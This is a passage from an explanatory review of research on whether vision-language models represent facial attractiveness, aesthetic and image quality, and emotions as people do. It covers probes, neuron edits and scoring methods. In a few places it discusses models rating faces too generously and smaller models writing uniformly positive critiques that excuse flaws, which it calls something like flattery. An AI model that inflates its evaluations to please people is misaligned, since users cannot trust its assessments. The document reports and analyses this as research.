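The results for ethnicity are less certain. Relative to White faces, all four models rated Black faces more favourably than people did, by 0.34 to 0.44 points. Claude, GPT and Grok did the same for West Asian faces, by 0.33 to 0.41 points. But the set contains only about 13 Black and 10 West Asian faces. For Black faces, the difference between Claude and people has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.62, so it could be very small or nearly as large as the human gender gap. Agreement among the models doesn't add much certainty about other faces, because they all rated the same few faces. Grandas and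 colleagues warn that the effects may reflect the particular people in the photographs.

The researchers also write that their settings capture each model's "internal representations of attractiveness". Turning off web search prevents a model from looking up an answer, but they still recorded what the model reported. The smaller gender gap, for example, could already be present in a model's internal values or arise only when the model answers.

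## Do models represent attractiveness and aesthetic quality as people judge them?

To test whether a model's internal representations match human judgements before it answers, researchers have to study networks whose internal states they can examine, rather than commercial models. The evidence on faces comes mainly from networks that represent pictures but cannot answer questions about them. For models that do answer questions, the best evidence concerns photographs and artworks.

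### Scoring a face by its similarity to a caption

Many studies of faces use CLIP, the model that *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. Training moves a picture's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and further from those of other captions. A researcher can then score a face for a trait by writing a caption and computing the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

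$$\cos(i, t) = \frac{i \cdot t}{\|i\|\,\|t\|}$$

Here $i$ is the vector for the face and $t$ is the vector for a caption such as "a photo of an attractive face". A higher cosine means a closer match.

CLIP doesn't write answers and wasn't trained to be polite to users, so politeness can't inflate this score. The researcher also doesn't fit anything to human ratings, so any agreement with people's ratings comes from what CLIP learned from captioned pictures. Ryu and Yanaka note that two newer models, Qwen3-VL and Google's open model family Gemma 3, use encoders whose training closely resembles CLIP's.

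Raw similarity can be misleading, however. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, found that even for the neutral caption "a photo of a person", Asian women scored higher than other groups and Black men scored lower. They therefore subtracted each face's similarity to the neutral caption:

$$\Delta = \cos(i, t_{\text{trait}}) - \cos(i, t_{\text{neutral}})$$

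They applied this to 18,000 computer-generated faces that varied in gender, ethnicity, age, smile, lighting and pose, with the other attributes held constant. The captions described warmth, competence and similar traits, but not attractiveness. Smiling changed the scores more than age did. It raised similarity to positive words and lowered similarity to negative ones, as one would expect from people.

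Lighting affected the scores about as much as age did, but it raised or lowered the scores for positive and negative words together, with a correlation of 0.93. Some lighting apparently made a face easier to match with any description. A researcher who scored faces only for "attractive" could therefore mistake an effect of lighting for attractiveness. Scoring the same faces for "unattractive" would help to detect this error. Hausladen and colleagues tested only one version of CLIP.

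*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 CLIP models with human ratings of 1,004 faces on 34 attributes. The models matched the human ratings better on attributes that people agree about. Across attributes, human agreement had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.76 with how well a family of models had learned the attribute.

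Captions could produce this pattern, because they are probably more consistent about traits that people agree on. Noise may also explain part of it, because average ratings are noisier when raters disagree, and no model can match noise. Impressions of things that a photograph doesn't show, such as trustworthiness, emerged only in the models with the most training data.

Roygaga and Bharati (2026), in *Understanding Human-Like Biases in VLMs via Subjective Face Analytics*, tested attractiveness directly in six CLIP-type models. For pairs of faces, they checked whether the face people rated higher also had the higher similarity score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They first used one fixed caption for every face, then five captions written for each face by a vision-language model. The table gives the average agreement across the six models.

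| Set of faces | Fixed caption | Captions by InternVL2 | Captions by a OneVision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Face Database | 57% | 76% | 70% |
| One Million Impressions | 66% | 78% | 69% |
| UAF | 60% | 76% | 73% |

With the fixed caption, individual results ranged from 50% to 70%. For trustworthiness, they ranged from 33% to 58%, which is close to chance or below it.

These percentages can be roughly converted into correlations. If both sets of scores are normally distributed and the pairs are random, the share of pairs in the same order is

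$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The overall average of 61% for the fixed caption then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, and the 77% for InternVL2's captions to about 0.75. Roygaga and Bharati conclude that captions written for each face bring the models closer to human impressions. But InternVL2 generated its captions from the face images, so some of the improvement may come from its own judgement. The fixed caption is a better test of the six models themselves, and it shows only a modest match with human impressions.

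The match may also partly reflect age. Roygaga and Bharati looked for visible features whose names lie close to the three traits they studied, one of which was "attractive", and "young" was among the closest in every model.

### Networks that never saw a caption

López and Triesch (2026), in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, trained twelve small networks on pictures of faces, without captions or ratings. These networks are variational autoencoders. An encoder compresses a picture into a code of 128 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. Training minimises

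$$-\text{ELBO}(x) = D(x) + R(x)$$

The distortion $D(x)$ is the error in the rebuilt picture, and the rate $R(x)$ measures how far the code departs from a typical one. The network can therefore represent a face with a high ELBO (evidence lower bound) accurately with a fairly typical code. According to the psychological theory of processing fluency, people tend to like what they can process easily. López and Triesch use the ELBO to measure that ease.

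The networks were not trained on anything about beauty, but their evidence lower bound (ELBO) for a face correlated with people's ratings of its attractiveness at between 0.24 and 0.32. The test used 597 faces from the Chicago Face Database, each rated by an average of 25 people.

The codes themselves contain more information. López and Triesch fitted a direction in each network's codes to the human ratings, and it predicted the ratings of new faces with a correlation of 0.53. They then rotated the networks' codes into alignment and used the direction from one network to predict ratings from another's codes. The correlation was 0.529 when both networks had learned from the same pictures, and 0.516 when one had learned from celebrity portraits and the other from ordinary Flickr photographs. Even networks trained on different pictures therefore arrange faces similarly enough that one direction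 works for both.

The directions from different networks also had an average cosine of 0.83, but the average was still 0.63 after López and Triesch shuffled the ratings among the faces. The rotation had already aligned the networks' codes for these faces, so even shuffled ratings produced similar directions. The predictions are more convincing because they were made for faces that weren't used to fit the direction or the rotation.

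Averageness explains some but not most of the result. People gave higher ratings to faces whose shape was close to the average for their gender and ethnicity, with a correlation of 0.27. The fitted direction predicted ratings about twice as well, and adding two measures of averageness raised its correlation with ratings only to between 0.55 and 0.57. López and Triesch standardised everything within eight groups by gender and ethnicity, so average differences between these groups can't explain the match, although age differences within a group still could.

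López and Triesch conclude that a network trained passively on pictures of faces captures only part of human aesthetic judgement. Measurements of the face, such as the distance between the eyes, predicted human attractiveness ratings and the ELBO about equally well (0.509 and 0.499). People's social and emotional impressions of the faces, such as how trustworthy, happy or feminine they looked, predicted attractiveness ratings much better than they predicted the ELBO (0.704 and 0.262).

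The comparison may exaggerate the difference. The same people gave the impressions and the attractiveness ratings, so anyone who liked a face could have scored it higher on everything. In addition, the ELBO measures how easily a network represents a face, and the network's codes allow a better estimate of attractiveness. The fitted direction might follow people's social impressions more closely than the ELBO does.

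### Beauty in a random network

A network may show some sensitivity to beauty without training. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2024) experimented with a randomly weighted AlexNet, an image network from 2012, in *The Spontaneous Emergence of "A Sense of Beauty" in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*. Petrova (2026) reported on the experiment in *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training*.

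Shu and colleagues generated 150 images of Asian women's faces and varied their beauty by editing them in small steps along a direction derived from existing beauty labels. Three adults checked that the results still looked like human faces. In the last convolutional layer, 2.4% of units responded differently depending on how beautiful the face was but not on which way it was turned, compared with 1.39% in an AlexNet trained to classify images. The statistical threshold was 0.01, so up to about 1% of units could have passed by chance.

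A classifier fitted to these units' responses could tell which of two faces had the higher level of beauty, but could not reliably tell which was more beautiful when both were at the same level. This suggests that the units mostly detected the edit, and little of what makes people prefer one individual's face to another's. The edit is still related to human taste, since the same classifier performed above chance on 200 real photographs of women that 100 people had rated.

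Shu and colleagues take their results as support for an innate sense of beauty. A simpler explanation is that random filters respond to many systematic changes in a picture, and that this edit changed features such as contrast or eye size. The selective units were most common in the first layer, which can detect only small local patterns. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't strictly control lighting, background, face shape and hairstyle.

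The experiment is most useful as a baseline for probes. If a classifier can partly predict human ratings from a network with random weights, the same success with a trained model may not be due to anything the model learned.

### Probing models that can answer

Ryu and Yanaka probed models that are closer to chatbots because they can also give ratings in words. The researchers tested the post-trained versions of Qwen3-VL (2, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion). At each layer, they averaged the internal states over positions to get one vector per picture, keeping the language model's picture and text positions separate.

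They then fitted a ridge regression, which chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \alpha\|w\|^2$$

Each row of $X$ is the vector for one picture, and $y$ contains the human scores. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. Because a vector can contain thousands of numbers, a probe fitted to a hundred pictures without this penalty could reproduce any set of scores, even random ones. Ryu and Yanaka chose the penalty's strength, $\alpha$, by testing 13 values on held-out parts of the training data.

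The main test used AADB, a set of photographs with human scores for overall aesthetic quality and for 11 attributes. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the probe's predictions and the human scores for new photographs. The probe used the text positions at the best layer, except for DINOv3, where it used the image encoder because DINOv3 was trained only on images.

| Human score | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 3 | DINOv3 |
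|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.72–0.73 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Object | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69–0.70 |
| Vivid colour | 0.69–0.70 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.69 |
| Content | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Lighting | 0.49–0.51 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.44 |
| Rule of thirds | 0.27–0.29 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Motion blur | 0.13–0.19 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.14–0.16 |

The probes predicted overall quality well but predicted some attributes, including motion blur, poorly. More than half of the photographs have the same human score for motion blur, which leaves little variation for a probe to predict. The poor result therefore doesn't prove that the models ignore blur.

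The probes found this information in more than one layer. In Qwen3-VL, they did about as well at the text positions as at the image positions throughout the language model. In Gemma 3, probes at the text positions improved from the early to the middle layers for attributes such as content, as one would expect if the language model gradually moves visual information to those positions. At the last text position, where a model begins its answer, the correlations for overall quality were 0.69 to 0.73.

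The model also did not have to be asked about aesthetics. Ryu and Yanaka replaced their instruction to assess the picture with "Describe the weather today in one sentence." For the smallest Qwen model, the correlation for overall quality fell only from 0.725 to 0.718.

On PARA, a second set of photographs, the correlations for overall quality were about 0.90 to 0.91. PARA averages each photograph's attribute scores over more than 20 people, so its scores may contain less noise. But its attribute scores are so closely related to one another that a probe for lighting could succeed largely by predicting overall quality.

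### Comparing the probe with the answer

Ryu and Yanaka also asked each model to rate pictures from 1 to 5. They compared these ratings with the scores that 200 individual people had each given to 50 photographs, and with 200 individual people's scores for a set of artworks. The table shows the average correlation between a model's ratings and one person's scores, as a range across the five models.

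| Method | Photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 0.46–0.57 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Probe fitted to general scores | 0.58–0.60 | 0.41–0.42 |
| Probe fitted to that person's scores | 0.59–0.61 | 0.57 |
| Answer after fine-tuning on that person's scores | 0.49–0.58 | 0.03–0.20 |

At most part of the gap between 0.10–0.23 and 0.57 is information that the models contain but leave out of their ratings. The personal probe learned from 100 other artworks that the same person had scored, whereas the model answered without any information about that person. Even a perfect report of general quality would miss personal taste, which affects judgements of abstract paintings more than judgements of faces.

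The probe fitted to general scores is a fairer comparison with the model's answers, because neither uses the person's own scores. For the smallest Qwen model on artworks, the answers correlate at 0.10, the general probe at 0.42 and the personal probe at 0.57. About a third of the gap between the answers and the personal probe therefore comes from fitting the probe to the person's own scores. For photographs, using personal scores adds almost nothing, because people in that set mostly agree with the general score.

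The general probe still has advantages over the model's answer. It learned from 100 scored pictures of the same type, and it can predict fractional scores such as 3.4 or 3.6, while the model has to print a whole number. When the probe learned from only 10 scored photographs, its correlations fell to between 0.44 and 0.46, no better than those of any of the five models' answers. So a probe's lead depends partly on how much it learns from human labels.

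Fine-tuning used the same 100 personal scores as the probe, but the probe did better in every case, by a small margin for some models on photographs and by a large one on artworks. Fine-tuning trained the models to predict the exact digit, so a near miss counted as wrong, like any other error. Ryu and Yanaka suggest that 100 examples may be too few to learn a scale this way. Comparing probes and answers on technical image quality, where personal taste matters less, shows more clearly what is lost when a model turns its representations into an answer.

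### Where the agreement could come from

A linear probe can agree with people even if the model contains no evaluation at all. Suppose that one weighted sum of the internal state gives a photograph's lighting and another gives its colour. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their weights, then

$$a\,(w_1 \cdot h) + b\,(w_2 \cdot h) = (a w_1 + b w_2) \cdot h$$

Any weighted combination of lighting and colour is therefore also a weighted sum of the state. If people's taste is roughly such a combination, the probe can learn the weights $a$ and $b$ from their scores, even if the model never combined lighting and colour itself.

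Ryu and Yanaka's results show this is a realistic possibility. In another test, they used a probe to predict the 11 attributes, then predicted each person's score from those 11 numbers alone. For photographs, this worked almost as well as using the whole internal state (0.56–0.60 versus 0.59–0.61). For artworks, it worked clearly worse, so the internal states for artworks contain useful information that the 11 attributes don't include.

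CLIP's similarity scores avoid this problem because the weights come from the model's own encoding of a word, but the scores agree with people's ratings much less. On the Chicago faces, CLIP's 57% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, while the autoencoders' fitted direction reached 0.53 on faces from the same database. The studies aren't strictly comparable, since López and Triesch compared faces only within groups. Still, once researchers had fitted a direction to human ratings, the autoencoders did better despite being small networks trained without captions.

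Captions probably explain some of the match for photographs, but not most of it. DINOv3 learned from images alone, and a probe still predicted overall quality from its internal states at 0.64 to 0.67, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 for the vision-language models. DINOv3 also differs from those models in architecture and training images, so their small advantage may not be due to language.

Colour, sharpness, smiles or youth in the pictures could still produce a match if they happen to go with high human scores. Ryu and Yanaka tested for this by altering the photographs. Turning them grey greatly reduced the success of the probe for vivid colour but not of the probe for objects, and warping them did the reverse. This shows that the two probes depend on different visual information, but not which information the probe for overall quality depends on.

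People also care about colour and youth, so a model that relies on them may be judging pictures much as people do if it gives them similar weight. López and Triesch correlated each facial measurement with human attractiveness ratings and then with the ELBO. The two sets of correlations were themselves correlated at 0.76, so measurements that went with high human ratings also tended to go with a high ELBO. This is better evidence of shared standards than a similar ranking of faces, because Grandas and colleagues found that commercial models can rank faces much as people do even though gender affects the models' ratings differently from people's.

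Ryu and Yanaka fitted probes to people's scores for figurative art and tested them on abstract art, and vice versa. The probes did worse on the new kind of art, where they predicted people's scores only slightly better than the models' answers did. So these probes did not measure how much a person would like pictures in general. This may be due to people's tastes rather than a flaw in the models, because someone who likes muted colours in a portrait may want bright ones in an abstract painting.

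Ryu and Yanaka tested only post-trained versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, so their results can't show whether post-training changed how these models represent aesthetic quality.

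## What is lost between the internal state and the answer?

Ryu and Yanaka's probes had an advantage over the models' own answers because they were trained on human scores. Tasks with a correct answer allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can sometimes solve them directly from a model's internal states without training anything.

### Encoders that do better than the full model

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tried this with six visual tasks. In one, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and four lettered dots mark candidates in a second photograph of the same scene, taken from another angle or in different light. The full model must give the letter of the matching point. To test the image encoder alone, Fu and colleagues compared its vector at the marked point with its vectors at the four candidates and picked the most similar.

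The researchers paired each of four encoders with the same language model and kept the encoder's weights fixed, so both tests started from identical vectors. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the tasks, as a range across the four encoders.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in the same scene | 25% | 53–82% | 17–29% | 24–25% |
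| Pick the closer of two objects | 50% | 84–89% | 62–66% | 59–62% |
| Match an artistic style | 50% | 68–76% | 43–54% | 43–45% |

The full models did little better with the picture than with a blank one. They also chose each option about as often in both cases, so many answers probably came from the language model's biases, such as a tendency to pick one letter.

The information was still present in the language model, but the model did not use it well. Comparing vectors worked about as well at most of the model's layers as in the encoder, although on some tasks it worked less well at the last layer. On most tasks, training the language model improved accuracy more than training the encoder or the connector with the same number of adjustable weights.

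These models are old, and newer ones do better. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right point 77% of the time on a test built from the same collection of photographs. On the harder task of matching the same part of two different animals or objects, it was right 44% of the time, while a read-out from its internal states at the relevant parts of the pictures was right about 60% of the time.

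### Following image quality to the answer

Rating a photograph's technical quality is more like rating attractiveness than solving these puzzles is, because answers are judged against people's average rating. Technical quality is less personal than attractiveness, though, since most people agree on whether a photograph is blurred. Li and colleagues studied technical quality in four Qwen3.5 models and a small Gemma 4 model, all post-trained.

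They asked each model about a photograph's quality, began its answer with words such as "The quality of the image is", and compared the logits of two possible next words:

$$s = z_{\text{good}} - z_{\text{poor}}$$

Like the expected value of a rating, this score can separate photographs that would all get the same printed answer.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes at every layer to people's average scores for 2,000 photographs from the KonIQ collection, and tested the probes on 2,015 others. The table shows Spearman's correlation with the human scores, with the question worded the same way throughout.

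| Model | Best probe in the image encoder | Probe on the last language layer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

In the smallest Qwen model, the correlation falls by about 0.05 between the encoder and the last layer, then by another 0.23 when the model turns its last state into a preference for "good" or "poor". In all five models, most of the loss occurs in this final read-out step. A second wording of the question raised the correlation somewhat for the three smaller Qwen models, up to 0.80 for the 4B model, but didn't close the gap between internal state and answer.

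The probes still had the advantage of 2,000 human scores, so Li and colleagues checked how much of the probes' success came from those scores. They fitted the same kind of probe to a randomly weighted copy of the smallest model's encoder. They also varied the number of scored photographs.

| Scored photographs | Probe on the trained encoder | Probe on the last language layer | Probe on the random encoder |
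|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

Even with all 2,000 human scores, a probe on the random encoder did worse than the model's answer (0.62). With the trained encoder, 100 scores were enough for the probe to beat the answer easily. The human scores therefore mostly helped the probe find information that the model already had.

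They were still necessary, because without any, none of the directions that Li and colleagues tried did as well as the model's answer. The best was the difference between the model's states for written descriptions of sharp and blurry photographs, which reached a correlation of 0.57. A probe on an encoder trained only to classify objects reached 0.88, almost as high as a probe on Qwen's own encoder. So a good probe for technical quality, like one for aesthetic quality, may need little more than ordinary visual features such as sharpness and exposure.

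### Colour over sharpness

The answers were noisier than the probes, but they also differed in other ways. Li and colleagues measured several properties of each photograph and computed partial correlations, which show how a model's score varies with a property among photographs that people rated equally. They did the same with a probe on the last layer. The table gives the ranges across the five models on KonIQ.

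| Property | Correlation with human scores | Partial correlation with the answer | Partial correlation with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourfulness | −0.02 | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Sharpness | 0.60 | −0.22 to 0.04 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Predicted aesthetic appeal | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.11 to 0.22 |

The models' answers favoured colourful photographs, although people's quality scores were almost unrelated to colourfulness. The answers also gave too little weight to sharpness, which mattered more to people than any other property measured. Both differences appeared in all five models and again on a second set of photographs. In four of the models, the answers also favoured pictures that a separate network predicted people would find beautiful. Li and colleagues had planned only the test of aesthetic appeal and noticed the colour and sharpness patterns afterwards.

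This distortion gives sharp, grey photographs lower scores than they should get, and vivid, slightly blurred ones higher scores. It isn't obviously flattery, because training a model to be polite would more plausibly raise scores in general, or only for the worst photographs. The preference for colour could come from web captions that praise vivid pictures.

The models may also have answered a slightly different question, since people who call a photograph "good" often mean that it looks nice. If the answers reflect that judgement fairly faithfully, less is lost between state and answer than the correlations suggest. However, when Li and colleagues compared the logits of "sharp" and "blurry" at the same position, the correlations with human scores were only 0.67 and 0.70 in the two models they tested, so more technical words didn't bring the correlations close to those of the probes.

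### Rewriting one neuron

A probe's output doesn't affect the model's answer, so Li and colleagues changed the model itself. If the information reaches the last layer and only the read-out is at fault, writing a better read-out into that layer should make the answer about as accurate as a probe's prediction from the same layer.

They used a single neuron, one of the many small units that make up the last MLP. For an input vector $x$, it adds to the internal state

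$$a(x)\,(u \cdot x)\,d$$

The vector $u$ determines what the neuron responds to, $d$ is the direction in which the neuron changes the state, and the gate $a(x)$ sets how strongly it acts. Li and colleagues chose a neuron whose gate stays nearly constant across photographs and questions. They pointed $d$ in the direction that raises "good" relative to "poor" and replaced $u$ with a new vector, scaled so that the neuron adds about $a(x)(c \cdot x)$ to the score $s$.

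To find $c$, they minimised

$$\sum \big(a(x)\,(c \cdot x) - [\,t - s_0\,]\big)^2 + \lambda\|c\|^2$$

over the 2,000 photographs and 12 wordings of the question. Here $s_0$ is the model's score without the neuron and $t$ is the human score, converted to the scale of the model's scores. If a photograph's score is 0.5 too low, the neuron should add 0.5. The last term keeps the weights small, as in an ordinary ridge regression. The solution takes about two seconds to compute once the model has processed the photographs, and it changes between 2,048 and 10,240 weights.

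The table compares the edited answers with the original ones and with a probe on the last state. Each figure is an average over 12 wordings not used to fit the edit or the probe, so the probe does a little worse here than before.

| Model | Original answer | Edited answer | Probe | Share of the probe's lead recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 96% |
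| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 86% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 98% |

In the smallest model, the answer placed 1,083 of the 2,015 test photographs within 15 percentiles of their human rank before the edit and 1,390 after it. The percentages in the table compare the answer only with the last-layer probe. The edit closes about 60% of the gap between the answer and the best probe in the image encoder.

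The edit is better evidence than the probe because the new signal has to pass through the model's final steps and affect its preference between two words. The edit also tested a prediction that could have failed. Across five models and four sets of photographs, the edited answers had almost the same correlation with human scores as the probe, even when the probe was worse than the original answer.

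But the vector $c$ comes from human scores, so the edit adds a judgement that uses the available information. It doesn't show that the model had already formed a judgement of quality and then failed to express it. There was also nothing wrong with the chosen neuron. When Li and colleagues tried 40 random neurons from the same layer in four models, the five with the steadiest gates worked almost exactly as well. In the two models where they tried other layers, the edit worked about as well from roughly the middle of the language model onwards (from layer 16 of 24 in the smallest model, with one exception). The information was available across many layers, but none of them made full use of it.

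Information that a probe can decode from a model's internal state may not affect the model's answer. In an experiment by Zhang, Qwen3-VL-8B had to find which of four abstract shapes in one picture matched a marked shape in another. It answered correctly 41% of the time, while a probe on the state at the answer position was right 64% of the time. Zhang then removed the part of the state that the probe relied on, and in another test made it two or four times larger. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the model's answer apparently didn't depend on that part of the state.

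The signal Zhang edited could be decoded but was not an internal representation, at least at that layer. Li and colleagues built a new route from the internal state to the answer, but they didn't test whether deleting the quality information made the original answers worse. The original answers do contain some of that information, since they correlate with human scores at 0.54 or more.

### What the edit does not repair

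The edit hardly affected how well the models did on other kinds of question. In the two models tested, ratings from 1 to 5 correlated with human scores at 0.62 and 0.73 before the edit, and answers to a yes-or-no question about high quality correlated at 0.68 and 0.66. Each correlation changed by less than 0.01. Results improved for other pairs of opposites, such as "excellent" and "bad", but by less than for "good" and "poor". The edited models did about as well as before when asked which of two photographs was better.

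This is a serious limit for ratings of faces, which are usually numbers. The models seem to turn internal states into digits through a partly different process from the one they use for "good" and "poor", and repairing one process does not change the other. The exact wording of the question also matters. An edit fitted to a single question reached 0.83 on that question but averaged only 0.72 across the 12 new wordings.

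The edit's effect also depends on the type of picture. On photographs artificially damaged with noise or blur, it lowered the correlation by 0.05 to 0.06 in the 4B and 9B Qwen models and by about 0.11 in the 27B model. On AI-generated images, it did almost nothing until Li and colleagues refitted it to human scores for such images, which raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.20. So a probe or edit fitted to one collection doesn't capture a general representation of quality that the model would use for any picture.

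The new neuron also affects the models' output when there is no picture. The unedited models gave "good" a higher probability relative to "poor" after positive sentences from film reviews than after negative ones. The edit reversed this pattern in all three models tested, and a version of the edit designed to leave text alone only partly prevented the reversal. The damage was limited, since the edited models answered general questions about pictures about as accurately as before.

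### How the answer is asked for and scored

Some information is lost because a written answer can't express it. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, measured this loss in ratings of facial emotion. They used 2,500 computer-generated portraits for which four psychology experts had each rated 40 emotions from 0 (absent) to 7. Eleven open models, with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, rated the same portraits.

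In the first method, the model wrote one list of emotions and ratings for each face, and any emotion it left out counted as 0. In the second, the researchers asked a separate question for each emotion, such as "Does this face express Elation?", and computed

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Three of the four experts saw elation in one portrait, but a Gemma 4 model left elation off its list. When asked directly, the model gave "yes" a probability of only 0.011. That was still higher than for 84% of the other portraits, so the model had ranked the face as fairly elated. Neither its list nor a printed "no" would have shown this ranking.

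Hallmen and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared disagreement}}{\text{average squared disagreement expected by chance}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The main results cover the five emotions on which the experts agreed most.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Models' written lists and one expert | 0.425 |
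| Two experts | 0.468 |
| Models' yes-probabilities and one expert | 0.553 |
| Average of three experts and the fourth | 0.563 |

The same models look worse or better than an expert depending on how the researchers collect the answer. On the stricter comparison in the last row, the models averaged 0.543, and only one was significantly better than the three experts.

A further test on 500 of the portraits showed that about half of the improvement came from asking about one emotion at a time and the other half from reading probabilities. Agreement rose by 0.059 when the models gave one digit per question instead of a list, and by another 0.048 when the expected value of the digit replaced the printed digit. Asking for yes or no instead of a digit made no significant difference after that.

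Averaging 16 written lists per face worked no better than the models' usual single list, presumably because every list had the same tendency to leave things out. In their study of attractiveness, Grandas and colleagues largely avoided both problems by asking for one number about one face and averaging several runs. Hallmen and colleagues' findings are therefore unlikely to explain why commercial models rated those faces so generously.

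There is another reason it can't settle that question. To compare probabilities with ratings from 0 to 7, Hallmen and colleagues converted them by rank. If a face had one of the highest probabilities for anger, it got one of the highest ratings experts had given for anger. They learned the conversion from half of the portraits and applied it to the other half, and they treated the written ratings the same way. The conversion removes any general tendency to rate too high or too low. Without it, the advantage of the yes-probabilities shrank from 0.128 to 0.021.

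The advantage was also small and inconsistent on real photographs. In a set of 2,052 pictures of people posing one of six expressions, choosing the expression with the highest yes-probability was on average 3 percentage points more accurate than asking the model to name the expression. Accuracy rose significantly for six models and fell significantly for two. When Hallmen and colleagues left out neutral faces, the average effect was slightly negative. But each photograph had only one correct expression, so accuracy couldn't reflect finer gradations, which had accounted for much of the improvement on the portraits.

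### Answers that owe little to the picture

An answer can also resemble a human judgement without depending much on the picture. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) collected photographs from an online forum where people ask for criticism of their work. Each photograph came with a title, a short description by the photographer and at least three critiques from other people. The researchers asked nine models to write critiques and measured their similarity to the human ones as the cosine between vectors summarising each text.

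For 500 of the photographs, the researchers kept the title and description but replaced the photograph with a different one or left it out. The table shows how similar the responses from five of the models were to the human critiques under the study's main prompt.

| Model | Correct photograph | Wrong photograph | No photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
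| Gemma 4 31B | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Averaged over all models and the prompts in this test, the correct photograph raised similarity by about 0.10 compared with a wrong one, but only by about 0.03 compared with none. The first comparison exaggerates how much a model gained from seeing the correct photograph, because a wrong one gives it misleading things to write about. The gain over no photograph was larger for the strongest models, at 0.09 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.07 for GPT-5.5.

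The similarity measure is crude. People's critiques of the same photograph scored only 0.51 against one another, lower than the score for GPT-5.5's critiques of photographs it had not seen. Much of the similarity must come from the topic and the usual style of a critique. Human annotators who compared the content of model and human critiques rated most pairs between "mostly different" and "half similar".

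The smaller models' critiques contain something like flattery. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe them as uniformly positive and inclined to treat likely flaws as deliberate choices, whereas human critics point out problems. The strongest models did name the defects. But a model can write a generous critique because it has learned what critiques usually sound like, without hiding a harsher evaluation of the photograph.

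The same could happen with a number. If a model tends to answer 5 when asked for a rating out of 7, even for a blank picture, then its ratings of real faces may stay close to 5 mostly regardless of the faces. Commercial models clearly use the picture when they rate faces, because otherwise their ratings couldn't follow the human ranking as well as they do. But a habitual answer could still pull the ratings up and narrow their range.

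### Gaps that kindness cannot explain

Similar gaps appear in tasks where there is nobody to please. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) showed four open models simple pictures of one to nine objects and asked how many there were. Most types of probe could decode the correct count from the state at the last word of the question, almost perfectly in Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes for the correct count peaked in accuracy at earlier layers than probes for the count the model was about to give, and the two kinds often relied on quite different directions in the state.

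Pushing the internal state from the wrong count towards the right one improved the models' answers, while pushing it in a random direction made them worse. The researchers had to know the correct count to choose the direction, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model could have corrected itself. In a more practical test that did not require knowing the correct count, the researchers used a probe to look for signs that the model was about to make a mistake. They asked again only in those cases, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points.

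Models sometimes give the answer that is usually correct instead of the one that fits the picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on pictures altered so that the usual number of something was no longer correct. In 50% of the cases where the smaller model still gave the usual number, and 62% for the larger model, a probe assigned more than half of the probability to the true number at some earlier layer, but later layers then favoured the usual number.

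Some information may also be lost because the model lacks suitable words for it. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models match shapes better when the shapes have names, and that teaching them made-up names for new shapes closes much of the gap. Zhang found that names improved the probes as much as the answers, so the gap between probes and answers stayed about the same. Either way, a lack of words seems unlikely to matter much for attractiveness, since people have plenty of words for it.

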